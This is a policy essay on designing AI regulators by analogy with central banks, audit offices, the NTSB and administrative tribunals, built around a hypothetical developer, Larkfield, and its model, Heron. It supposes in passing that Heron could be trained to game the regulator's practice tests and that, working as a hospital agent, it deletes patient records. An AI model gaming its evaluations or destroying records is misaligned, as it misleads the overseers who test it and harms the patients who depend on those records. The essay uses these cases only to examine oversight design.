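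A central bank has a narrow goal. The US Federal Reserve has to balance stable prices against employment, but Congress doesn't ask it to protect privacy or copyright. A legislature could give an AI regulator a goal almost as narrow, such as keeping developers from releasing models that give attackers serious new abilities, but it would have to leave bias, jobs and competition to other agencies.

An AI regulator's results are much harder to measure than a central bank's. Over five years, a central bank can be judged on 60 monthly inflation figures. Suppose the chance of a serious accident each year is 5% under a good AI regulator and 10% under a poor one. The chance of five years without an accident is then 77% under the good regulator and 59% under the poor one. Congress could learn very little from five years without an accident about which kind it had.

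Congress could instead look at intermediate results, such as how many hours testers need to defeat a model's safeguards. But nobody yet knows how closely such figures track the danger. A measure also tends to become less reliable once officials use it as a target, a problem named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. If the regulator's reputation depended on Heron's results on twenty practice networks, Larkfield could train Heron to fail on those twenty.

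A central bank doesn't compile the figures people use to judge it. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the consumer price index, and the Fed has no say in it. This arrangement is a good argument for keeping AI testers separate from the officials whose success their tests would measure. The testers would also need protection from dismissal. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the bureau's head hours after it published weak employment figures.

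Fed governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the Fed funds itself, mostly from interest on the securities it holds. Congress could let an AI regulator fund itself by charging developers fees, as New York's new office will. But independent funding protects an agency from Congress more than from the president. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, gets its money from the Fed without an annual vote in Congress. In February 2025 its acting director, whom Trump had chosen, requested no money for the next quarter.

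An AI regulator could have a fairly narrow goal and its own income, but outsiders could not yet check its results. Until measurement improves, a legislature that gave the regulator a central bank's freedom would have trouble telling good judgement from luck. It would have to judge the regulator by its published reasons and tests, which is weaker accountability than judging a central bank by the inflation rate.

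### Should the body that sets interest rates supervise banks?

Central banks also lend to commercial banks that run short of cash. The lender needs to know whether a bank is insolvent or only short of cash, and the supervisor has the files needed to tell. This is the main argument for letting a central bank supervise the banks it may have to rescue.

Supporters of separating bank supervision from monetary policy worry that a central bank blamed for bank failures may keep interest rates too low in order to spare weak banks. They also worry that a scandal at one bank may damage the central bank's credibility on inflation, and that combining the two jobs gives unelected officials a great deal of power.

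In 1995 Goodhart and Dirk Schoenmaker reviewed these arguments and examined 104 bank failures in 24 countries. Failures were less common where the central bank was also the supervisor, but the two economists did not treat this as decisive because the countries differed in so many other ways. They found no overwhelming case for either combining or separating the two roles. They also noted that rescues increasingly needed taxpayers' money, which brought in finance ministries whichever agency supervised the banks.

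Later research supports both sides. Joe Peek, Eric Rosengren and Geoffrey Tootell found in 1999 that supervisors' confidential ratings of American banks could improve forecasts of inflation and unemployment. Supervision can evidently help a central bank set interest rates, although a separate supervisor could in principle share its ratings with the central bank. In 2005 Vasso Ioannidou compared the three federal agencies that supervise American banks. When the Fed raised interest rates, it became less strict with the banks it supervised, but the other two agencies, which have no role in monetary policy, did not.

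Ioannidou's result is good evidence that one job can affect how an agency does another, because all three agencies faced the same economy. The effect also appeared in an institution with strong protection from politicians, so independence from the president would not by itself stop an AI agency's other work, such as security, from influencing its safety judgements. The European Central Bank, which took over the supervision of the euro area's largest banks in 2014, tries to limit the problem by using different staff for monetary policy and supervision.

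### Northern Rock, August and September 2007

In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates and moved banking supervision from the Bank to a new agency, which became the Financial Services Authority (FSA). The Bank had a poor record as a supervisor. It had failed to prevent the collapse of BCCI, a bank where fraud was widespread, in 1991, and of Barings, which a single trader bankrupted in 1995.

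Under a written agreement, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised individual banks, the Bank of England monitored the financial system as a whole, and the Treasury had to authorise any rescue. The three were known as the Tripartite authorities.

Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, got only about a quarter of its funds from ordinary savers and borrowed most of the rest in financial markets. Those markets froze on 9 August 2007. On 13 August Northern Rock warned the FSA that it would be in trouble if the freeze continued, and the FSA soon told the Bank and the Treasury. All three knew about the danger roughly a month before the public did.

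| Body | What it could do | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| FSA | Question Northern Rock and press it to find a buyer | Money to lend |
| Bank of England | Lend against good security | Day-to-day knowledge of Northern Rock, and authority to risk public money alone |
| Treasury | Authorise a rescue and guarantee savers' deposits | A workable plan, and a law for taking over a failing bank |

Officials spent most of that month hoping the markets would recover or that a stronger bank would buy Northern Rock. Lloyds TSB was interested, but wanted a loan of up to about £30 billion from the authorities. The Bank's governor, Mervyn King, thought that lending on this scale to support a takeover was a decision for the government, and the government did not offer the loan. King was also reluctant to make cash more freely available to banks generally, because he thought easy rescues would encourage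 reckless borrowing. By about 10 September the chance of a sale had gone.

The remaining option was an emergency loan from the Bank of England. King believed that the law ruled out secret lending, so savers would find out. At 8.30 pm on Thursday 13 September, the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked for help, before the authorities had finished arranging it. According to the parliamentary Treasury Committee's inquiry report, *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*, officials settled the terms in the early hours of Friday and announced them at 7 am. Long queues formed outside some branches that day, in the first run on a British bank since Victorian times.

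Joining the queue was sensible because deposit insurance covered only the first £2,000 of a person's savings in full, and 90% of the next £33,000. The run eased only after the Chancellor, Alistair Darling, guaranteed all existing deposits on 17 September. The Bank's loan had come 32 days after Northern Rock's warning, and the guarantee savers needed came three days after the loan.

### Was the division to blame, or the lack of a leader?

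Northern Rock is the strongest historical case against separating emergency response from supervision. The Bank of England could lend but had little responsibility for any particular bank, and the Financial Services Authority, which knew Northern Rock best, had no money to lend. If Mervyn King, the Bank's governor, had supervised Northern Rock, he might have seen its dependence on markets well before August 2007, and he would have found it harder to treat its survival as somebody else's decision.

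But the FSA did pass on its warning within days, so it did not withhold information that another agency needed. Some of the delay would also have occurred under a single agency, because Britain had no special procedure for a failing bank and its deposit insurance encouraged people to withdraw their money.

Merging the agencies would not have improved the supervision of Northern Rock. The Treasury Committee blamed the bank's directors first, for a "reckless business model". It also found "a substantial failure of regulation" at the FSA, according to The Independent, and thought the three-body system lacked clear leadership. The regulatory failure and the lack of leadership are separate faults, and a legislature can correct the lack of leadership without merging the agencies.

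The three bodies also had a warning from their own rehearsal of a national banking crisis in 2004. Another parliamentary committee later concluded that the Treasury's lack of preparation was already evident then but that officials did little about it, according to Bdaily's *Treasury were 'flat-footed' over Rock* (2009). In 2008 the Treasury Committee wrote that new legislation was no "panacea" for the arrangement's failings and called for practical steps, as quoted in Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2008).

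It was also unhappy with the government's later plan to rename the committee on which the three bodies sat. MPA's *Treasury calls for clearer responsibilities* reports its complaint that the plan still left unclear who had executive authority in a crisis. Several bodies were now formally responsible for financial stability, whereas previously none had been.

I don't think the leadership explanation is a complete defence of the split, because dividing the jobs created the need for a leader. Still, one person with clear authority could have decided in August whether to finance the sale to Lloyds, and prepared the guarantee before announcing the loan. Northern Rock is therefore better evidence for naming one decision-maker in advance than for putting every job in one agency.

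In 2007 three bodies knew the facts for a month but could not decide what to do. The US emergency order of June 2026 went wrong in almost the opposite way, because the Commerce Secretary acted within about a day, before anyone in government is known to have checked the facts. An AI emergency procedure has to guard against both indecision and action on unchecked facts.

### How Britain redesigned the system

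A 2009 law gave the Bank of England the power to take over a failing bank and sell it or wind it down. In 2013 the government abolished the Financial Services Authority and moved bank supervision back to the Bank of England, while a separate Financial Conduct Authority took over consumer protection. The Bank was then responsible for interest rates, bank supervision and emergency lending, and assigned them to different committees and staff.

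The redesign also settled who decides when public money is at risk. The Bank must formally notify the Treasury if it sees a material risk to public funds. The Chancellor may then direct the Bank to lend in order to protect financial stability. The Bank's experts run the ordinary work, but an elected minister can take responsibility for the most expensive decisions.

The new arrangement had a small test in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed in the United States on a Friday and put its British subsidiary in danger. By Monday morning the Bank of England had sold the subsidiary to HSBC for £1, without using taxpayers' money. That was far quicker than the response to Northern Rock in 2007, though the subsidiary was much smaller and had a willing buyer.

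The American parent's case is a reason not to credit the merger with too much, because having the information and the power in one institution did not ensure that anyone used them. The Fed was both the bank's supervisor and its potential lender, yet the Fed's own review found that supervisors had been slow to recognise the bank's weaknesses and had then failed to make it fix them quickly enough.

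### Two signatures for an emergency loan

The Fed can normally lend only to banks. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets it lend more widely in "unusual and exigent circumstances", and in September 2008 it used this power to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurance company. Many members of Congress disliked that unelected officials had committed so much money to one firm, so in 2010 Congress required the Treasury Secretary to approve each emergency programme in advance.

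The Fed has to act first, normally by a vote of at least five of its seven governors. It cannot design a programme to rescue a single failing company, and it must report to Congress within seven days of authorising emergency lending. The governors know the financial system and have some distance from politics, while the Treasury secretary answers to the president for the use of public money.

The Treasury secretary's approval of emergency lending need not take long. Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023, and by Sunday evening the Fed had a new lending programme with the secretary's approval. But the secretary can also refuse. In November 2020 Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin declined to extend several pandemic lending programmes past the end of the year, although the Fed said publicly that it wanted to keep them all.

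For AI, a technical body could certify that a model had a dangerous ability or a serious weakness, and a senior official could then decide whether to restrict it. The Treasury Secretary has to approve an emergency programme before the Fed lends, but the AI official would need to be able to restrict a model first and get the technical finding a few days later, because a dangerous model would stay in use while officials waited for the finding.

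The ban on single-company programmes is also worth adapting. A rule could require officials to state the danger in general terms and restrict every model that meets the description. Such a rule would have required officials in June to show that no other model was as dangerous as Anthropic's. It would be less useful where the danger comes from a bypass that works on only one model.

All this depends on the two signatories being able to disagree. The president can fire the Treasury Secretary at will, but not the Fed's governors. Whether Congress could give an AI body the same protection is now mostly a question of constitutional law.

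### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to dismiss commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he accused them of none of these.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that this protection from dismissal violates the Constitution. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to dismiss those who use it on his behalf. It overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners.

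The majority also argued that voters need to know whom to blame when officials use power badly. British MPs made much the same complaint about Northern Rock. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the three dissenters replied that the Constitution has no specific provision on dismissal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. They also asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the new rule.

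The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the majority wrote that an agency uses executive power whenever it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. An agency that could refuse Heron a licence or write binding standards for Larkfield would almost certainly fit that description.

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Supreme Court refused by five votes to four to let Trump remove Fed governor Lisa Cook while her lawsuit continued (*Trump v. Cook*, 2026). He had accused her of making false statements in mortgage applications, which she denies. The majority held that a governor is entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before dismissal, and that courts can review the president's reasons. It also held that the governors' protection from removal is constitutional, because the Fed follows in the tradition of the national banks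 that Congress founded in 1791 and 1816.

The justices did not decide whether the accusation, if true, would justify dismissing Cook. They set a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to the job. Trump can try again with a proper procedure. He did so in October by setting up a committee of inquiry, a month after the Fed raised interest rates against his wishes (Rugaber, 2026, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*).

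All three members of the White House hearing panel hold posts in Trump's administration. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that Cook refused in November to appear before them. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* concludes that the Supreme Court's ruling only partially insulates the Fed. The Fed still raised rates under a chairman Trump had appointed that year, which suggests that its remaining protection has some effect.

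Congress probably cannot extend the exception to AI regulation by giving the job to the Fed. In a footnote to the *Cook* ruling, the Court cautioned that it was not endorsing extra regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that courts may judge other agencies by whether they have a counterpart from the country's founding era. An AI regulator has no obvious counterpart from that period.

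### What is left for a new agency

An agency that only tested AI models and published its findings would have a much better claim to have its head protected from dismissal than one that also licensed them. The Supreme Court noted in *Slaughter* that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress to legislate. It did not say that Congress may protect the heads of all fact-finding bodies from dismissal.

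Since June 2026, this has given American legislators a new reason to separate testing from licensing. If one agency does both, the president can dismiss all its leaders, including those in charge of testing. The leaders of a separate body that tests models for Congress might keep their jobs after an unwelcome finding.

To keep this protection, a tester might have to give up the power to compel developers to cooperate. A power to make Larkfield hand over Heron, with penalties for refusing, might look like carrying out a mandate against a private party. A tester without that power would be more independent of the president but would depend on developers' goodwill, as AISI does. Courts have not yet said which powers a tester could hold without losing the protection.

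A fixed term now offers little security to officials at an agency with executive power. The Supreme Court said in *Cook* that, without protection from dismissal, a term's expiry date limits how long an official can serve but does not guarantee service until then. By the Congressional Research Service's reading, the Court also did not settle whether the president can directly dismiss officials whom an agency's head appoints. Even a protected chief tester inside a licensing agency might therefore not be safe.

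Congress can still control how an agency decides. The Congressional Research Service mentions requiring a quorum or a supermajority. Suppose an AI commission had three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needed four votes to act. The president's party could not act alone, but the president could dismiss the other two members, as Trump did at the FTC. The commission would then be unable to act until the Senate confirmed a fourth member.

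The effect of that paralysis would depend on the default. Without a quorum, nobody could approve Heron if it needed a licence. If Heron could instead go on sale unless the commission objected, nobody could stop it, which would suit a president who wanted fewer restrictions on AI.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Slaughter*, pointed out that presidents now effectively control the rule-making and judging that Congress had given to independent agencies. He asked whether Congress would have given the agencies so much power had it known this would happen. Congress would know this when legislating on AI, so it could write the most important thresholds into the statute instead of leaving them to the agency, or require the agency to publish each test result by a fixed date. A president could replace the official in charge, but the successor would have the same duty, and only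 Congress could repeal it.

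## Audit offices and accident investigators: independence without power to order

Since 1921 Congress has had an auditor outside the president's chain of command. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can tell an agency that it is wasting money or breaking the law, but cannot order it to stop. Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) does similar work for Parliament. Accident investigators such as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also have wide access to evidence but cannot order the companies and regulators they criticise to change. If an AI tester has to give up power to keep its independence, these bodies are the best guide to how much influence it would still have.

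### How an audit office works

Most audits by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) begin with a request from Congress. Requested audits and those Congress orders by law took up 96% of the resources GAO spent on its investigations in the year to September 2025, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report, Fiscal Year 2025*. The auditors collect records, interview officials, publish their findings and recommend changes. They then check at least once a year whether the agency has made those changes.

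| | GAO | NAO |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to | Congress | The House of Commons, mainly its Committee of Public Accounts |
| Who chooses the head | The president, after a congressional commission suggests at least three people; the Senate must confirm the choice | The House of Commons, on a motion from the prime minister that the committee's chair, normally an opposition MP, must support |
| Term | 15 years, not renewable | 10 years, not renewable |
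| Who can remove the head | Congress, for causes such as neglect of duty | Both Houses of Parliament |
| Access to records | A legal right to agencies' records, with some exceptions | A legal right to the records of the bodies it audits |

British auditors are not allowed to question the merits of a policy's objectives, so they could ask whether AISI spends its money well, but not whether Britain ought to regulate frontier models.

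Both offices report that governments take most of their advice. Agencies had carried out 77% of GAO's recommendations after five years, against a target of 80%. The British government accepted or partially accepted 96% of the NAO's recommendations in the six years to March 2025, according to the NAO's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026). The British figure is less impressive than it looks, because a department can accept advice and never act on it. Either office could also raise its rate by recommending easier changes.

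Agencies have a worse record on some of the most important recommendations. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) shows that the Defense Department carried out 17 of 79 priority recommendations in a little over a year. GAO found that the Internal Revenue Service carried out one of 26 in about nine months.

### When an agency refuses

The law on GAO's access, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, gives an agency 20 days to answer a formal demand for a record. If the agency refuses, GAO can report the refusal to the president and Congress, then sue after another 20 days. But GAO cannot sue over activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. That exception could matter if Congress asked how the NSA decides which AI models are dangerous.

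Agencies can also stop answering auditors. GAO tried to check whether staff of DOGE, the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, had received ethics training and disclosed their financial interests. According to MeriTalk, the president's office said DOGE staff had the same training as its other employees but did not respond to requests for the records, so GAO could not establish who had complied. NOTUS's *Congress’ Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE* reports that basic questions remained open more than a year after the team began work.

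The office also depends on Congress for money. Its main appropriation has not risen since 2024, and it hired fewer than ten entry-level staff in fiscal 2025, down from 201 two years earlier.

GAO's independence from the president faces a new test. In November 2026 Trump chose Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office, to lead it. Members of Congress had 24 hours to propose candidates, while the previous search took more than a year (Heckman 2026, *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader*). A Senate committee approved Ueland on 1 December, but the full Senate has not yet voted. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, has stopped his party from including Ueland in a single vote on many nominees (Heckman 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation*).

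Lindgrensavage (2026), in *A Senate committee just advanced Russ Vought’s deputy to be budget watchdog*, objects that Ueland has supported the administration's attempts to cancel spending without Congress's consent, which GAO considers unlawful. A 15-year term as head of GAO would protect Ueland from later presidents and hostile Congresses, so the value of long tenure depends on who is appointed. Newhouse (2026), in *Congress — not the president — should appoint the next GAO head*, reports that a coalition of groups from across the political spectrum wants Congress to make the appointment.

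### Bowsher v. Synar

In 1985 Congress tried to give GAO's head, the Comptroller General, power over federal spending cuts. If the forecast budget deficit was too large, the Comptroller General would work out how much to cut from each programme, and the president would have to order those cuts. Congressman Mike Synar sued.

The Supreme Court struck down the arrangement in 1986 because Congress can remove the Comptroller General. The ruling, reproduced by FindLaw, holds that Congress may not keep that power over an officer who carries out the law, even though Congress had never used it. The majority thought that officials obey whoever can dismiss them, so Congress would in effect control how the law was carried out.

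Justice Byron White, dissenting, found this unrealistic. Congress can remove the Comptroller General only for listed reasons and by a joint resolution, which needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Justice Harry Blackmun, also dissenting, would have struck down the removal power, which nobody had used, and kept the budget law.

Read with *Slaughter*, the case means that an official whom only Congress can dismiss may investigate and report but may not give orders. GAO's independence from the president therefore depends on its not having that power.

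The 1985 law also shows how a tester could lose that independence by accident. If Congress put an AI laboratory inside GAO and required the president to withdraw Heron whenever the laboratory found it dangerous, the laboratory would give no orders, but its finding would decide the matter, much as the Comptroller General's calculations did. Requiring the president to publish an answer to the finding within a week would be much safer, because the president would still make the decision.

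### An investigator who may have to blame the regulator

In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Windsor, Ontario, but the crew landed safely. The NTSB recommended a safer lock, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, let the manufacturer make changes voluntarily instead of ordering them. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

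The NTSB then relied on the Transportation Department, the FAA's parent, for money and administrative support. Congress made the board fully separate in a law passed that December, reasoning that an investigator may have to criticise other agencies and can do so properly only if it is "totally separate and independent" from them. The law would not have saved the second DC-10, because the board had already said what was wrong with the door, and even after 1974 it could not make the FAA act.

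After a crash, the board's investigators usually reach the site within a day. They recover the flight recorders, examine the wreckage and interview witnesses, under subpoena if necessary. The airline, the manufacturer and the unions may lend technical experts, and the FAA always takes part. These outsiders help gather facts but do not write the analysis. The board excludes lawyers and insurers. A preliminary report normally follows in about a month. The full investigation often takes one to two years, and in major cases the board's members vote in public on the probable cause.

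The law keeps the board's report out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight over its wording. The transportation secretary must answer each recommendation to the department within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting any part of it. By the board's own count, regulators and companies have adopted about four-fifths of its recommendations.

The FAA may be right to refuse some of the board's recommendations, because it has to consider what a new rule would cost, while the board can recommend a change without showing that it is worth the money. If the board wrote the rules itself, it would have to weigh those costs and, after the next crash, investigate its own work.

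The board is less independent of the president than of the FAA. In May 2025 Trump dismissed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, although the law allows dismissal only for cause. The board mostly investigates, which might strengthen its members' claim to protection from dismissal after *Slaughter*. But it also hears appeals from pilots who have lost their licences, and a court could well treat that as executive power.

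### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down after a single faulty sensor reading. It did so repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

The FAA had certified the MAX in 2017, but Boeing employees did much of the checking. American law lets the FAA delegate such work to a manufacturer's staff, who act for the FAA while the manufacturer pays them. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not learn of the change. A regulator can delegate checks and still understand the product, but here the FAA relied on Boeing to tell it what had become dangerous.

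The period between the crashes is even more relevant to AI. In November 2018 the FAA told airlines how pilots should respond if the nose went down unexpectedly. The next month its staff estimated that, without a fix, the MAX would have about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. After the second crash, China, the European Union and others grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March 2019.

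This fits the argument that officials are slow to find fault with something they approved. The FAA said in its defence that it had no data linking the two crashes until that day. But it had the estimate, which the public learned about only at a congressional hearing in December 2019. If the FAA had published it a year earlier, airlines and foreign regulators could have challenged the decision to wait.

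The separate investigator did not help in time either. Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations, and the NTSB took part because an American company had designed the aircraft. In September 2019, six months after the second crash, the board reported that Boeing had tested how pilots would react to MCAS, but not with all the alarms that a failed sensor would set off. The board made seven recommendations to the FAA.

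The board had found a similar weakness in 2014, when it concluded after a battery fire on a Boeing 787 that Boeing had wrongly assumed how badly a battery could fail and that the FAA had missed the error. It recommended training FAA engineers to make manufacturers justify such assumptions. The FAA certified the MAX a little over two years later. Even the power to order the training might not have changed much, because an agency can train its engineers and still accept bad assumptions.

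Congress responded more forcefully in 2020, with a law that gave the FAA more control over the Boeing employees who act on the agency's behalf and required closer scrutiny of assumptions about pilots. The investigators' findings helped make the law possible, as did those of journalists and Congress's own staff.

### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter hit a passenger jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Six weeks later the NTSB reported that, according to the FAA's own data, helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of those cases they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. At one point on its permitted route, a helicopter could pass 75 feet below a plane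 landing on the runway the jet was using.

The board urged the FAA to close that stretch of the route whenever the runway was in use, and the FAA agreed within days. In January 2026 the board put much of the blame on the FAA for placing the route there and for failing to review its data or act on earlier warnings. Air traffic staff had proposed changes years before. For more than 15 years, the board had also been asking for equipment that shows pilots the aircraft around them. It criticised the Army too, and found that the helicopter's crew had not kept clear of the jet.

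The FAA regulates safety and runs air traffic control, so it had both the data and the power to close the route, and the warnings did not get lost between agencies. It followed the board's advice on the route almost at once, but only after 67 deaths had made that advice very hard to refuse. The board's advice on equipment, which would have cost aircraft owners money, had gone unheeded for years.

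### What auditors have found out about AI

Audit offices have so far looked mostly at how governments use AI and prepare for its risks. In December 2024 GAO reviewed 17 assessments of AI's risks to critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies, and found that none measured both how likely a harm was and how bad it would be. In July 2025 it reported that uses of generative AI at 11 agencies had risen from 32 to 282 in a year. GAO says agencies have since acted on its recommendations to improve their oversight of AI. In Britain, the Committee of Public Accounts complained in March 2025 that the government had published only 33 records describing the algorithmic tools it used.

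GAO could also investigate the June shutdown. Congress could ask it to find out whether anyone in government checked Amazon's finding before Lutnick signed the order, and most of the evidence would be in agency files. GAO would have more trouble getting records from developers, because it can subpoena a private company's records only if a law or an agreement already entitles it to see them. Congress would have to pass such a law before GAO could demand Heron's logs.

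### What an AI accident investigator would need

Suppose Heron, working as an agent for a hospital, deletes patient records. An investigator would need the instructions it received, the tools it used, a log of its actions and the exact version of the model and its safeguards, but Larkfield may replace that version within weeks. When a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024, the cockpit recorder kept only two hours of sound, and the audio of the accident was recorded over before anyone saved it. The NTSB had recommended 25-hour recorders in 2018. An AI law could require developers to keep logs for a fixed period and to preserve the model as soon as they learn of a serious accident.

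Unlike air crash investigators, who cannot repeat a crash, investigators of an AI incident can run the same model again. They may need many attempts, because a model can respond differently each time. If Heron deletes the records in one run out of 1,000, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is about 10% in 100 runs and about 95% in 3,000. Investigators would therefore need computing power and direct use of the model, not just a demonstration arranged by Larkfield.

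AI investigators would also need people to talk to them. Aviation has a useful model for near misses. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI investigator could offer engineers similar terms, and prosecutors could still collect their own evidence of deliberate wrongdoing. The EU's AI Office would find this harder, because it can fine the companies it questions.

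The investigator could withhold details that would help an attacker until Larkfield fixed the fault, but should still publish what the licensing office knew, when it knew it and what it decided. Publishing the FAA's estimate of 15 crashes, for example, would not have helped anyone crash a plane.

A final report after a year, or an answer after 90 days, would come too late for most models. The investigator should instead follow the example of the urgent advice after the Washington collision by publishing the most important facts within weeks, recommending a narrow remedy and finishing the analysis later. It should also be able to study near misses without waiting for a death, and to examine accidents in government laboratories.

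Congress could put such a body in the executive branch, like the NTSB, or in its own branch, like GAO. It could more easily give an executive body the power to enter a laboratory and seize evidence, but the president could probably dismiss that body's leaders. A congressional body would be better protected from the president and could perhaps use Congress's own power to demand documents, but under *Bowsher* it could never order Larkfield to switch Heron off.

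## Courts and tribunals: who decides a contested order

An accident investigator can't order Larkfield to switch Heron off, but some official will need that power and will sometimes use it wrongly. If Larkfield objects, the dispute could go to a judge who works for the agency that issued the order, a separate tribunal, a federal judge or a jury. US law uses all four, and the Supreme Court has recently changed which disputes each can decide.

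### Judging one's own case

Suppose an AI agency investigates a company for hiding a failed safety test, brings charges and then holds the hearing itself. Officials who have spent months building the case will find it hard to conclude they were wrong. They may also remember rumours from the investigation, which the company never had a chance to answer.

The Supreme Court considered whether the same body may investigate a case and then decide it in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). A Wisconsin medical board had investigated a doctor and then planned a hearing on whether to suspend his licence. The Court unanimously held that doing both jobs does not in itself violate due process. It presumed that officials are honest, and pointed out that judges who issue arrest warrants may also preside at the trial. A doctor who objects has to show a real risk of bias, such as a financial interest in the result.

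Congress had already gone further than the Constitution requires. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, staff who investigate or prosecute a case may not advise on the decision, except openly as witnesses or lawyers. They may not supervise the judge who hears the case, and the judge may not discuss disputed facts with anyone in private. The judge works for the agency, but the agency can't rate the judge's performance or pay bonuses, and it can dismiss the judge only if a separate board finds good cause.

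These rules apply only where another statute requires a formal hearing, and they exempt the agency's heads and applications for a first licence. Testers who had spent a month attacking Heron could therefore advise the official deciding whether to approve it. If the agency later held a formal hearing to revoke the approval, the staff who had built the case against Heron would have to stay out of the decision.

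The record of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) shows why such rules do not end suspicion. A Wall Street Journal analysis found that from late 2010 to early 2015 the SEC won about 90% of contested cases before its own judges and 69% in federal court. The SEC chose where to bring each case, so it may have kept the easier ones for its own judges. But in 2022 it admitted that its computer systems had let enforcement staff open memos by the staff who advised the commissioners on how to decide cases, and in 2023 it dismissed 42 cases.

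The limits on dismissing the judges are now in doubt. In February 2025 the Justice Department said it would no longer defend those limits. Ogletree Deakins' *New challenges loom for OSHA and OSHRC amid quorum issues* warns that employers could use this position to challenge the judges' authority.

### Which fines need a jury

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court took some penalty cases away from agency judges. The SEC had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors, and fined him and his firm $300,000 after an in-house hearing. The Court held that this violated the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees a jury in the kinds of lawsuit old common-law courts heard. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the remedy mattered most, because a fine punishes rather than restores what someone lost. The SEC's charge also closely resembled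 ordinary fraud.

The effect on AI fines would depend partly on the duty the developer broke. If Larkfield lied to customers about Heron's test results, the charge would resemble common-law fraud, and Larkfield could probably insist on a jury. Missing a deadline for filing a safety framework has no common-law equivalent. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977) the Court let a tribunal fine two employers without a jury after workers had died, because Congress had created safety duties unknown to the common law. In *Jarkesy* the Court did not overrule that case, but it told courts to apply the exception sparingly. A law that relied on the exception for every AI fine would be risky.

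In June 2026, the Supreme Court upheld a safer design by eight votes to one. The Federal Communications Commission had fined AT&T $57 million over its handling of customers' location data. The Court allowed the procedure because AT&T did not have to pay unless the Justice Department sued and proved the whole case to a jury from scratch. *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) notes that the Court relied partly on the statute's explicit right to a jury. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could copy the procedure, provided that an unpaid fine accrues no interest and the agency can't use it against the company in other matters.

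The drawback is delay, because under the communications law the Justice Department has five years to sue, and it may decide not to. The agency that understood Larkfield's offence would depend on lawyers in another department unless Congress let it bring its own lawsuits.

An AI regulator would have remedies other than fines. In a second ruling on the same day, about a penny-stock trader, the Court held that the SEC can recover illegal profits without proving that the victims lost money. JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026) reports that the Court treated this as an equitable remedy, which courts traditionally granted without juries. An order to withdraw Heron resembles an injunction, which is also equitable, so *Jarkesy* mainly limits fines. *Jarkesy* also does not bind the states, because the Seventh Amendment applies only to federal proceedings.

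### Workplace safety: three bodies for three jobs

The workplace safety law of 1970 went beyond separating functions within one agency and split them among three bodies. NIOSH, the research institute, studies hazards, OSHA sets and enforces standards, and the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC) hears appeals. An employer has 15 working days to contest a citation, and one of the commission's judges then decides the case. That decision becomes final after 30 days unless one of the three commissioners orders a review. The losing side can then take the case to a federal appeals court.

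According to OSHRC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Budget and Justification* (2026), OSHA carried out 30,283 inspections in the year to September 2025, and the commission received 1,615 new cases. Its judges closed 1,753 cases that year, but only 23 after a hearing. The separate tribunal therefore affects most employers through the settlements they negotiate while a hearing is possible. Because so few cases reach a hearing, there are few rulings from which to judge whether the tribunal is fairer than OSHA would be.

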